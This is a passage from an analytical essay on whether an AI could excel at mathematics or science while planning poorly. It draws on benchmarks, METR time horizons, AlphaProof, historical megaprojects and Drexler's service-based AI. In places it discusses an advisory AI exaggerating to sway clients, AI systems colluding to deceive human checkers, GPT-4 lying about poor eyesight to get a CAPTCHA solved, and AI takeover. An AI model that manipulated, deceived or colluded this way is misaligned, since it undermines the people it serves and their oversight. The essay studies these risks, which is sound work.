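His other evidence of specialisation is weaker than it looks. When he removed the general factor, the remaining scores correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average, but the method nearly guarantees this. All five benchmarks counted about equally towards the factor, so removing it leaves roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. Those differences have to add up to about zero, so with five benchmarks the average correlation should be about −0.25 even if getting better at one task doesn't make a model worse at another. Two pairs stayed positively correlated, which is more informative: competition mathematics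 with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that a system can be good at many tasks without having a single underlying intelligence. It notes that the models that scored best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, did not always give the answers people preferred or perform best on practical tasks. This is a good reason not to rely on one test, but it doesn't show how many separate mechanisms a model has, because even abilities with a common cause need not correlate perfectly.

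A general factor can also only summarise abilities that somebody has tested. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that benchmark makers usually try to cover a skill with a huge number of questions, often without defining the skill clearly. No number of questions can guarantee full coverage of something as open-ended as reasoning. The same is true of planning. Thousands of questions that each take a person a few minutes may never show whether a model can keep a project going for a month.

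### Neuropsychological tests

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use with people. One was a set of matrix puzzles, and another was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Crane and colleagues had used with savant artists. In the third, the player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. When the player finds it, another token is hidden in a box that has not yet held one. A good player avoids boxes that can no longer hold a token.

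The models received a record of all their earlier moves at every turn because they had no other memory of them. The 11 people who played for comparison scored 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with one, so the little difficulty they had was mostly in remembering. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures, even though they had the record.

The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to use information they already have. That may be true of some models, but part of their difficulty was probably in reading the pictures. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 0.63 with the picture alone and 0.99 when it also got a written description that added no new information. On text-only versions, the best models did at least as well as the people on all three tests.

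The card-sorting errors are more relevant to planning. When weaker models worked from pictures, they made most of their mistakes after finding the right rule. They drifted away from it or went back to a rule that had already proved wrong. This looks a little like goal neglect, in which Duncan's participants could state a rule but failed to follow it. However, card sorting was also the test on which most models came close to human performance.

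Average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, that figure is very uncertain, but it gives no sign that models with the highest general scores have unusually weak executive functions. None of the tests requires much planning, since the player never has to work out a long sequence of moves in advance.

### A machine that only proves theorems

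Machines built for one task are a better place to look for separate abilities than models that developers made to be general. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A neural network suggests next steps, and a search program modelled on AlphaZero explores the promising ones. Whenever Lean accepts a proof, AlphaProof trains on it. To create practice problems, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.

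AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Only five contestants solved the hardest of the three. A separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems finished one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean for the systems, and some proofs took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arrangement.

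AlphaProof works only in Lean. It can't hold a conversation, book a train or decide which theorems are worth proving. It does plan in a narrow sense, because a long proof has intermediate goals and the search has to abandon lines that fail. But it can only plan proofs, because every action it can take is a proof step.

AlphaProof is therefore much clearer evidence than any savant that a machine can be brilliant at a demanding task and have no general planning, because its lack of planning doesn't have to be inferred from a test it might have failed by misunderstanding the instructions. Its design is similar to that of Yudkowsky's shallow theorem prover, so it also shows that he was right to think something like that prover might work. But it doesn't resolve his objection that no known theorem would save the world.

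Its lead over general systems also lasted only a year. At the 2025 olympiad, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. They worked in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems for them. This matters if the main concern is what developers build first. A company that wants a machine to do mathematics can build a specialised prover, but it may get equally good results from a general model that it can also sell to lawyers and programmers.

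### Leaving out a field of knowledge

Developers might instead build a general model that lacks dangerous knowledge. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed texts about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, from a large training dataset, then trained language models from scratch on the rest.

These models did poorly on questions that stood in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, but their general abilities were unaffected. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even when researchers trained the models further on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, roughly as much text as 2,000 novels.

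The models lacked the knowledge from the start, as in a developmental condition, but their other abilities seem to have developed normally. So a model can lack knowledge of one field without doing worse in others, even though knowledge of different fields correlates almost perfectly across models. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, for example, scores on health questions correlated at 0.98 with scores on law and ethics questions.

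However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody gave it to them, and a more capable model might infer more of it from neighbouring fields. The experiment shows that a developer can keep a model ignorant of particular facts by leaving them out of its training data. This is useful for safety, but it does not make the model unable to plan.

Planning would be much harder to filter from training data than information about dangerous viruses, which is concentrated in a fairly small number of technical texts. Almost everything people write about involves pursuing goals. A recipe is a plan for making dinner, and many novels are about plans that go wrong. Removing all such texts would leave very little to train on. If Yudkowsky is right that mathematics is full of goals and subgoals, a developer couldn't remove them without also removing the mathematics.

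### Uneven profiles

General models are also uneven, even when no one has filtered their data. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities. It scores models in ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and visual processing.

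GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and remembering new things. This profile closely resembles that of the AI scientist Ngo imagined in 2021.

How serious such a gap is depends partly on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting each area equally. Under equal weighting, a model with 90% for processing speed and 0% for long-term memory gets nine points towards a total of 100, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information should count as generally intelligent.

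*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean as one alternative to the ordinary average. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so strength in one area can't easily make up for weakness in another. For example, GPT-5's working memory scored 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for pictures and 50 for combining different kinds of material. The ordinary average of these scores is about 44, but the geometric mean is about 2, and it would be exactly 0 if the calculation did not replace the zero with a tiny number.

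Neither average is right for every purpose. A machine that proves theorems doesn't need to hear, so it makes no sense to multiply by its score for sound. But if a task needs several abilities at once, multiplication is more accurate, as in Kovacs and Conway's account of test items. For a weak pivotal act, one would have to know whether the act needs the ability that the machine lacks. If it does, the weakness that makes the machine safe also prevents it from performing the act.

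The profile also has no score for general planning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this kind of definition leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to act independently towards a goal. A model could therefore do well in all ten areas and still be unable to run a project, much as EVR did well on standard tests but could not keep a job.

### Mathematics and long tasks

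Two series of tests come closer to comparing mathematical skill with planning in general models. FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI runs, consists of problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. A typical problem in the original set would take a specialist hours, and the hardest would take days. Epoch added a harder fourth tier in July 2025.

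When Epoch launched the fourth tier of FrontierMath, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 problems in the fourth tier. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was no longer hard enough to distinguish the best models.

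METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how well they handle long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a chosen success rate, usually 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person four hours.

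*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

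AI models have improved at mathematics and long tasks together. In 2026 the best models reached the limit of what both tests can measure, so it is difficult to tell whether they are still much better at one than at the other. METR also doesn't seem to have published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, the model with the record in mathematics.

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, but it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person between three and four hours. Reynolds points out that many models make up for their lack of memory by taking in a great deal of text at once or by looking things up, which he calls faking persistence. But a man with amnesia can still turn up to his appointments if he keeps a good diary, and a model that writes itself notes may be able to pursue a goal without remembering it in the usual sense. The lack of a human-like ability is therefore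 not a very dependable safeguard.

Ngo's AI scientist would lose track of its work over a week or a month. METR's measurements stop being reliable beyond sixteen hours, or two working days, just before such a machine would fail. They rule out the idea that general models lose track of their work after a few minutes, as GPT-4 often did, but they don't show whether the best models do so after a week.

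A rough guess is possible, but it depends heavily on how the success rate declines with task length. The table below assumes a model with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The middle column uses an S-shaped curve on which the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly as METR found for models in 2025. The right-hand column assumes the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, so the model's chance of success halves every 16 hours.

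| Length of task for a skilled person | Success with a gradual S-shaped decline | Success with a constant risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (two working days) | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (one working week) | 31% | 18% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 12% | 0.1% |

A model with a constant risk of failure per hour would resemble Ngo's machine, since it would be useful for a day or two but would almost never complete a month-long project. A model with the same time horizon but a more gradual decline in success rate would still complete about one such project in eight, and someone could run eight copies of it. These limits might not last long, because the time horizon grew from minutes to many hours in about three years.

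Time horizons also measure more than planning. Longer tasks tend to be harder in other ways, so a model may fail because it doesn't know enough rather than because it loses track of what it is doing. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real-life tasks. Somebody else chooses the goal, a score usually shows whether the model has reached it, and nobody tries to stop the model. Shallice and Burgess's patients did well on tests like these but failed when they had to divide their time among several jobs without prompting. Completing a 16-hour software task is much better evidence of planning than solving the Tower of London, but it doesn't show that a model could run a company or overcome determined opponents.

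Even a perfect correlation between skill at mathematics and skill at long tasks would not prove that one skill produces the other, because developers train their models for both. They reward correct answers to mathematical problems and also finished pieces of software, since customers will pay for a model that can work on its own. Similarly, medical students who know a lot of anatomy usually know a lot of pharmacology because they have had to study both.

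This counts against Ngo's hope that developers would not reward long-term memory or persistence. Companies have had strong reasons to reward both. Whether an AI could be brilliant at science but unable to plan may therefore matter less than whether anyone with enough money wants to build one.

To find out whether skill at mathematics brings skill at planning, researchers would have to train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on something else. In 2025, Maggie Huan and her colleagues did a small version of this by taking copies of a general model with 14 billion parameters and training them further on only mathematics. Copies trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer by any route, also tended to improve at other kinds of task, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them.

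The first result is what Yudkowsky would expect, because the model seems to have learned methods that work outside mathematics. The second suggests that a developer who chose the training method carefully could raise one skill without raising the others. But the model already had broad abilities before the extra training, and the tests were short. Repeating the experiment with a much stronger model, and with tasks that take people a week, would be a far better test of whether a model that is brilliant at mathematics becomes a good planner by default.

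## Historical projects and the division of labour

Studies of savants, patients, experts and AI models examine one mind at a time, but nobody has done anything as large as a pivotal act alone. Big projects combine people with different skills, most of whom do not need to understand how the whole project fits together. So a machine that plans badly might still take part in such a project if the people around it do the planning.

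Planning a project of this kind involves at least three jobs: directing the search for a solution by deciding which approaches to pursue and which to drop, choosing experiments, and carrying out the solution despite possible resistance from other people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to find its solution, while the campaign to eradicate smallpox started with a vaccine. Neither project was a pivotal act. The Manhattan Project, for example, did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb in 1949.

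### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and took just under three years, according to *Project Management in Extreme Situations*. Scientists ran the early research, but *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, describes how they moved into a supporting role in 1942, when the government put Army engineers in charge. Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command that September. His predecessor had delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once, and Groves acted within two days to get it.

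Scientists and managers shared the job of directing the search. In May 1942 a committee of scientists compared four ways of producing the material for an atomic bomb, could not pick a favourite, and recommended pursuing all of them. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes James Conant, a chemist who helped to run the programme, explaining that anyone who dropped a method so early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

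That October, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material each bomb would need. He expected an error of 25% or 50%, but they told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Even so, he left the scientists to choose a reactor design and gave them a week to do it, because he thought that even a wrong decision was better than none.

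Choosing experiments was mostly the specialists' job. *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019) examined experiments from 1943 to 1945 and found that the scientists lacked adequate theory, suitable instruments and an established organisation. According to a summary in R&D Today, theory and experiment influenced each other so continuously that it was nearly impossible to tell which came first. A manager could hardly have given the laboratory a complete list of experiments in advance, because each result changed what was worth testing next.

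Managers and institutions carried out most of the solution. The chemical company DuPont took charge of producing plutonium. The Chicago scientists, who complained that their laboratory was turning into a subsidiary, ended up mainly as consultants. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. It also removed the families who lived on the Tennessee site. Gosling thinks secrecy helped a great deal because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

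Because of the secrecy, many workers learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. They had done skilled work towards a goal they did not know, because somebody else had divided the project into tasks.

The division of labour was less clear at the top. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that he also had to deal with living quarters, mail censorship and salaries.

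### Smallpox eradication

The smallpox vaccine was more than 170 years old when the World Health Organization began its intensified eradication programme in 1967. The introduction to Henderson's *Smallpox Eradication* attributes the programme's success to slight changes in how people used the vaccine, old methods of tracking disease, and the way the programme organised its resources. New equipment also helped, including a two-pronged needle that, according to the Center for Global Development, made vaccination easier.

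Most of the planning was therefore about carrying out a known solution. WHO could not order governments to take part, and the chapter *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980* in its official history has separate sections on obtaining national agreements and on keeping governments interested. Staff also had to persuade people who did not want the vaccine. D. A. Henderson, who led the programme for much of this time, wrote in *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme* (1987) that its most important lessons included measurable objectives, checks on the quality of vaccines and work, and recruiting the best possible staff.

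Leaders of the programme helped to write its official history, and Gosling worked for the department that inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories. Both histories may therefore give management too much credit.

Even with a vaccine, the programme had to search for a good strategy. Early on, the physician William Foege and local staff investigated outbreaks in eastern Nigeria and found that smallpox was much less contagious than many people believed, as Henderson recalled in Healio (2013). Limited measures around each outbreak could stop it quickly, without first vaccinating the whole population. Some people then wanted to end mass vaccination and rely entirely on finding and containing outbreaks. Henderson saw arguments against this, and pointed out that many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967.

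Nobody at headquarters had asked Foege to find out how contagious smallpox really was. He and his colleagues found a better strategy while carrying out the existing one. Henderson also includes continued research into seemingly paradoxical observations among his lessons, which suggests that such discoveries were more than a single lucky accident.

### A machine that supplies answers

The best case for a narrow machine starts with Groves, who in October 1942 had money, authority and a talent for organising people but did not know how much material a bomb needed. A machine that could only calculate that number would have been enormously valuable to him without needing to plan anything. It would have stayed valuable for some time, because the scientists' estimate roughly doubled during 1942, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that the project would need three times as much material as earlier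 estimates had indicated.

People would choose the questions, the machine would answer them, and people would test the answers and act on them. A mix of abilities that would leave a person helpless alone can be very useful in an organisation, where others supply what is missing. The machine would also be fairly safe if it really could do nothing without people.

The case is much weaker for projects like smallpox eradication. A machine could perhaps have invented the vaccination needle or worked out how contagious the disease was. But the programme already had the vaccine, and most of its effort went into persuasion, supplies and supervision. A machine that only gives answers would have been little help with those.

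The engineer Eric Drexler proposes a more ambitious version of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Developers would build many AI services, each for a particular kind of task, instead of one general agent. His model is the human organisation, which can do things no individual can because it divides knowledge and work among specialists. A company that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemists, engineers, financial managers and people who deal with customers. Drexler argues that coordinating them has only limited overlap with what any of them knows. If he is right, an AI system could use one part for the chemistry and a different part for coordination.

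His example is engineering design. One component talks to the client, another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications, and others propose designs, simulate them and score the results. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world. People review the designs and decide what to build.

Drexler expects people to keep control of strategy even if machines become much better at it, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He accepts that machines will take over decisions where speed is critical, as in financial trading and missile defence. But strategic decisions usually leave time to think. He also argues that people can set the objectives of research and watch for danger without slowing it down, as they can when they take part in the work itself.

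An adviser could still manipulate the people it advises. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if the client follows it and nothing otherwise. An honest description gives a 50% chance that the client will agree, and an exaggerated one gives a 90% chance. An AI system trained to get results will exaggerate, since that raises the expected result from 50 to 90. Drexler suggests training it instead on how good the result would be if the client agreed. That value is 100 however the plan is described, so the system gains nothing by exaggerating.

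This removes one reason to manipulate people, but it doesn't make the plan itself safe. Drexler also warns that customers may choose the systems whose advice is most appealing, so competition could bring manipulation back.

Drexler also expects AI services to automate managerial tasks as well as technical ones, until together they can do almost anything. General planning could then exist in the system as a whole even if no component had it. He concedes that somebody could use the same services to build a dangerous general agent. So his argument is more about how to arrange very capable machines than about whether a narrow one would be enough. Ngo, whose own hopes were somewhat similar, called Drexler's ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

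### Specialists who plan

The obvious objection is that the specialists did more than answer questions. In the summer of 1944 the Manhattan Project came close to failing. Los Alamos's preferred bomb design would not work with plutonium, and the plants meant to supply uranium were badly behind schedule. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks around what had been only a backup design.

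Oppenheimer had also found a way to help the uranium plants. The project's leaders had treated the production methods as competitors. He suggested feeding the other plants with the output of a method they had passed over, which the Navy was developing separately. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running. Lenfle thinks that combining the methods very probably saved the uranium side of the project.

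Oppenheimer's suggestion did not answer any question the managers had asked. He could make it because he understood both the science and what the rest of the project needed. This fits Yudkowsky's view that science itself requires planning, including planning experiments.

The scientists also seem to have needed to know what their work was for. Groves preferred to tell people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. *Here's your damned organization chart* recounts that the physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos in April 1943 over this policy. He told Oppenheimer that it meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Los Alamos held a weekly meeting where scientists could learn how their work fitted together, though Groves thought it was useful mainly for morale.

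The workers who did not know they were helping to build a bomb are a poor model for the machine, because it would replace the scientists, who worked under quite different conditions.

This does not prove that scientific ability and planning are inseparable, because research careers select people who can do both. In principle, a manager could have asked a machine what each production method would yield, and then noticed that the methods could feed one another. But that manager would have needed much of Oppenheimer's understanding. Lenfle thinks a project like this cannot be managed without leaders who can supervise all of it and who understand how the different approaches relate to each other. A machine that only answers questions is therefore most useful to people who could almost find the answers themselves.

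### Surprises

Much of the work in both projects was adapting to things nobody had foreseen. The trouble with plutonium became clear only when Los Alamos received the first samples made in a reactor, which behaved differently from the tiny amounts tested before. A machine could not have deduced this from the older measurements if they did not contain the relevant information. To save time, managers skipped building small trial plants, and in December 1943 Groves had to shut down a new production line because of repeated faults.

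Good planners also prepared to be wrong. When Oppenheimer recommended stopping most of the work on the failed plutonium design, he wanted the laboratory to be able to restart it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month. The results that had ruled out the design were new, and he thought the scientists might have misinterpreted them.

These people were adaptive experts, able to change their methods when the problem changed. A machine that lacked this ability could still be useful if people brought each surprise back to it as a new question, but this would slow the work. If a project met 1,000 surprises and people spent a day on each in turn, they would need almost three years, about as long as the Manhattan Project lasted. They could deal with many surprises at once, but a rival who let a machine make the decisions might still finish first.

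Reorganising Los Alamos in two weeks was fast enough because its competitors also worked at human speed. Drexler's claim that strategy leaves people time to choose is plausible for a government that revises its plans over years, but less convincing for a developer trying to stay ahead of others using faster machines.

### Answers that people cannot check

The managers of the Manhattan Project often could not judge the science for themselves. In November 1942 they discovered that the physicist Arthur Compton was building an experimental reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. He had not told Groves or the committee in charge of the research. Groves needed several days, and help from scientists including Oppenheimer, to conclude that it posed little danger to the city.

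Groves could get a second opinion because other physicists understood the reactor about as well as the people building it. If a machine's answer were beyond every human expert, no person could give that second opinion. Drexler would have other, equally capable AI systems check the machine's proposals for faults. He thinks those systems could collude to deceive people only under peculiar and fragile conditions. He may be right, but people would then be trusting several machines they cannot check instead of one.

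He also admits that even effective human oversight "is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because systems that give people what they think they want can still do harm. For example, a client can understand every feature of a design without foreseeing how it will affect everyone else.

People can sometimes test an answer without understanding it. Groves reluctantly agreed to test one of the bombs in the desert because so much about it remained uncertain. Smallpox staff could see whether an outbreak had stopped, and a method that worked in Nigeria also worked in Pakistan, India and Brazil. A plan to stop every other AI developer would be much harder to try out on a small scale, because the other developers could hear about the trial and prepare.

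## How far the human findings carry over to machines

Almost everything that savants, patients and experts can teach us about AI depends on an analogy between people and machines. Someone who cites a calendar savant assumes that whatever lets him excel at naming the weekday for a given date, while other people run his life, could also exist in a machine. Someone who cites von Neumann as evidence that different abilities go together makes a similar assumption.

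### The analogy as an argument

Written out, the hopeful version has three steps:

1. Some people have an outstanding skill but plan poorly.
2. Machines resemble people in whatever respects make this possible.
3. So a machine could have an outstanding skill and plan poorly.

People who do outstanding research usually plan at least fairly well. The worried version of the argument is that a machine able to do such research would therefore plan at least fairly well too. Both versions depend on this inference from people to machines.

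The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the philosopher Paul Bartha's two-part standard for judging arguments from analogy. First, in the familiar case, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the further feature being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, which means that the two cases don't differ in anything the connection depends on.

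One of the encyclopedia's examples is that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would begin with a proof of the result about rectangles. The perimeter fixes the sum of the two sides, the area is their product, and numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. In a box, the surface area fixes the sum of the areas of three faces, and the product of those areas is the square of the volume. Everything used in the proof has a counterpart in three dimensions, so the analogy is good even though boxes and rectangles differ in many other ways.

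Merely counting similarities would therefore be a mistake. The ways in which artificial neural networks resemble brains matter only if they are what allow a skill to exist without planning. According to Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, the philosopher John Norton is stricter still and thinks philosophers should stop looking for a universal formula for analogies, because each one depends on a particular fact about the cases.

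It is fairly clear why calendar savants can be highly skilled yet poor at planning. The calendar follows fixed rules, so naming the weekday for a date takes hardly any planning. Since this is due to the calendar rather than the person, it holds for anything that does the calculation, including a phone, which can't plan at all.

EVR's case is different because he had developed his abilities before his operation, which happened to spare what the tests required. A machine would share this history only if a developer trained a good planner and then damaged it in a way that impaired its planning but spared its skill at a particular task.

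It is unclear why human scientists tend to plan well. Research may require planning, but universities may also turn away people who can't plan, or the same genes and schooling may improve both abilities. Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect a machine that is good at research to plan well too.

Cases where a person has one of two abilities without the other are better evidence about what is possible in machines than cases where the two always occur together. If one person can do a task while planning badly, there is a way of doing it that doesn't require good planning, and a machine might use it too. But if everyone who does a task plans well, the task may still not require good planning. Nobody becomes a chess grandmaster without years of study, which takes some organisation, but chess programs can play at that level without organising their own study.

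The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments from analogy that make an idea worth taking seriously from stronger ones that make it probable to some degree. Human savants make it worth taking seriously that a machine could be brilliant at one task and plan badly. To make such a machine probable, they would have to be evidence about which methods training tends to find, and nothing about a savant's childhood seems to bear on that.

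### Bostrom and the talents people lack

The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* (2014) that normal human talents require specialised brain circuits as well as enough general intelligence. He pointed to people with very specific deficits. People with congenital amusia, for example, can't recognise or hum a simple tune but are normal in most other ways, and some autistic people have great difficulty with social understanding but do well in other areas.

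Bostrom argued that if some people lack a brain circuit that most people have, there may be useful circuits that everybody lacks. A machine with no more computing power than a human brain might then have talents that no human has, and some of these might help it enormously with strategically important tasks.

Plaut showed with a damaged network that a specific deficit doesn't prove that a talent has its own circuit. But Bostrom's argument requires only that abilities can vary separately, and there are other reasons to think that humans don't have every possible ability. Bats, for instance, find their way by sonar.

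Anyone who hopes for a weak pivotal act has reason to worry about this argument. If planning is separate enough for one machine to lack it, another machine may be superhuman at planning and mediocre at most other things. Humans may also lack talents that a machine could have. Someone with amusia can learn from other people that tunes exist, but nobody could tell humanity which talents it is missing, so tests based on human abilities might not detect those talents in a machine.

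In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom wrote that machines raise profound issues only if they have enough general intelligence to replace people "across the board". But he argued that a machine that was very good at improving AI systems could use that skill to acquire others. No savant can do this. This possibility is a particular problem for the proposal to use a narrow AI for alignment research, since Yudkowsky thinks that such an AI would have to write AI code.

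### Schneider's savant systems

Schneider calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with marked deficits. Unlike chess programs, they can combine information from many subjects and respond to new situations. They can also write a ten-page paper in seconds. But they make things up, agree too readily with their users, reproduce biases in their training data and sometimes behave erratically.

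Schneider uses the idea to argue that AI could skip the roughly human-like stage that many people expect to come before superhuman AI. Her reason is that developers have no incentive to remove a superhuman ability just to make a system's abilities match a person's. People waiting for a machine that thinks like a person might therefore get no warning of a more dangerous one.

This seems right, but the argument is about uneven abilities in general, and none of the deficits Schneider lists is poor planning. She also says that chatbots can already achieve complex goals, sometimes with human help. GPT-4, for example, could not solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it got a person to solve it by claiming to have poor eyesight.

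Her examples come mostly from models of 2023 and 2024, so they can't show which deficits will last.

### Ranking minds on one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept Schneider's argument and extend it. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they see no neutral way to weight them. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another formula would be about as reasonable and give a very different result.

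They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with strengths and weaknesses that look odd to people. For instance, changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program misidentify what is in it. Experiments suggest that the programs respond consistently to features of the picture that people can't see, although critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing.

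As part of their case, they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's observations about "poor correlations among different types of intellectual skills in humans", but they give no figures. The positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively, is a serious problem for this claim, because the correlations usually average about 0.45 to 0.50, which is not poor. They also think savants challenge the assumption that high ability in one area tends to go with high ability in another, but a tendency allows for exceptions, and savants are rare.

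A correlation of 0.5 between abilities still leaves much room for disagreement about who is more intelligent. Suppose ten abilities each follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5. If you pick two people at random, whoever is better at one ability will also be better at any other about two-thirds of the time. The chance that one of them is better at all ten is 2/11, or about 18%, compared with 0.2% if the abilities were uncorrelated. In the other 82% of cases, which person ranks higher depends on how much each ability counts.

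The choice of formula matters much less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, at least for people. If one scale adds up five of the ten abilities and a second scale adds up the other five, the two scales still correlate at 0.83. Most reasonable formulas would therefore rank people in a fairly similar order.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that psychologists' tests leave out much of what minds do. They mention seeing, grasping objects, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues. They may be right that these abilities are part of intelligence, but they would need evidence that these abilities correlate weakly with the ones the tests measure.

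Their better argument is that a correlation found in one species need not hold for other kinds of mind. The figure of 0.83 would fall if the comparison included bats and chess programs. General language models can be misleading because their scores correlate even more closely than people's do. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73, which implies that two scales with no tests in common would correlate at about 0.93. But AlphaProof would do extremely well on a scale made up of formal proofs and score zero on most others, so the strong correlation among general models reflects which models developers have chosen to build.

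So Chilson and Schwitzgebel are probably wrong about human correlations but right that machines need not follow the human pattern. This makes a brilliant machine that plans badly more plausible, but also harder to recognise. As they point out, a system's bizarre failure at a simple task doesn't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. A machine that fails the Tower of London may still be good at other kinds of planning.

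### Differences that matter

Every person, savants included, is born with a brain that evolved for survival and practises planning from early childhood. Someone who can't keep a job can usually still work out how to get a drink from the kitchen. "Poor planning" in a person therefore means poor by human standards, and no human case shows someone who is skilled at one task but can't plan at all outside it. AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, comes much closer to having a skill without general planning. This difference suggests that skill and planning are easier to separate in machines than in people.

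A machine with the planning ability of a human patient might not be safe. After his operation, EVR still started a business. The business failed, but a machine that could start one could already take significant actions in the world.

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) explain this by evolution in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. People walk without effort because their ancestors' survival depended on it, but they find chess difficult because survival never depended on chess. Chess turned out to be much easier for computers. This supports Ngo's claim that an AI might become good at science before it becomes good at gaining power. But it doesn't show that planning is hard for machines, and their recent progress on long tasks suggests otherwise.

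People also have to organise much of their own learning, which may explain some of the connection between their skill and their ability to plan. Developers organise a machine's training, so the lack of known cases of excellent mathematicians who lost the ability to plan in infancy is even weaker evidence about machines than about people.

A machine's abilities depend on what its developers choose to train. The essay *The bullseye framework* supports its case against expecting an AI catastrophe with the example of the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose belief in wild conspiracy theories made no difference to his chess. The essay argues that training will likewise remove the flaws that hurt an AI's performance at its own task and leave others in place.

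Fischer's false beliefs about politics never lost him a game, so chess gave him no reason to correct them. Training a machine only on chess would likewise leave uncorrected any flaws that did not affect its play. But few flaws would be irrelevant to a machine built for a pivotal act, because its task would involve so much of the world. Also, a false belief about politics is not a weakness in planning. The essay predicts that an AI will be especially flawed at things it was not meant to do, such as conquering the planet. But one reply was that developers may well train an AI in many of the abilities that conquest needs, including strategic planning and getting people to do what it wants.

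Human evidence also covers only human levels of skill. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, isn't good at chess compared with the best computers. The range from beginner to Carlsen is only a small part of what is possible, so patterns within that range may not continue beyond it.

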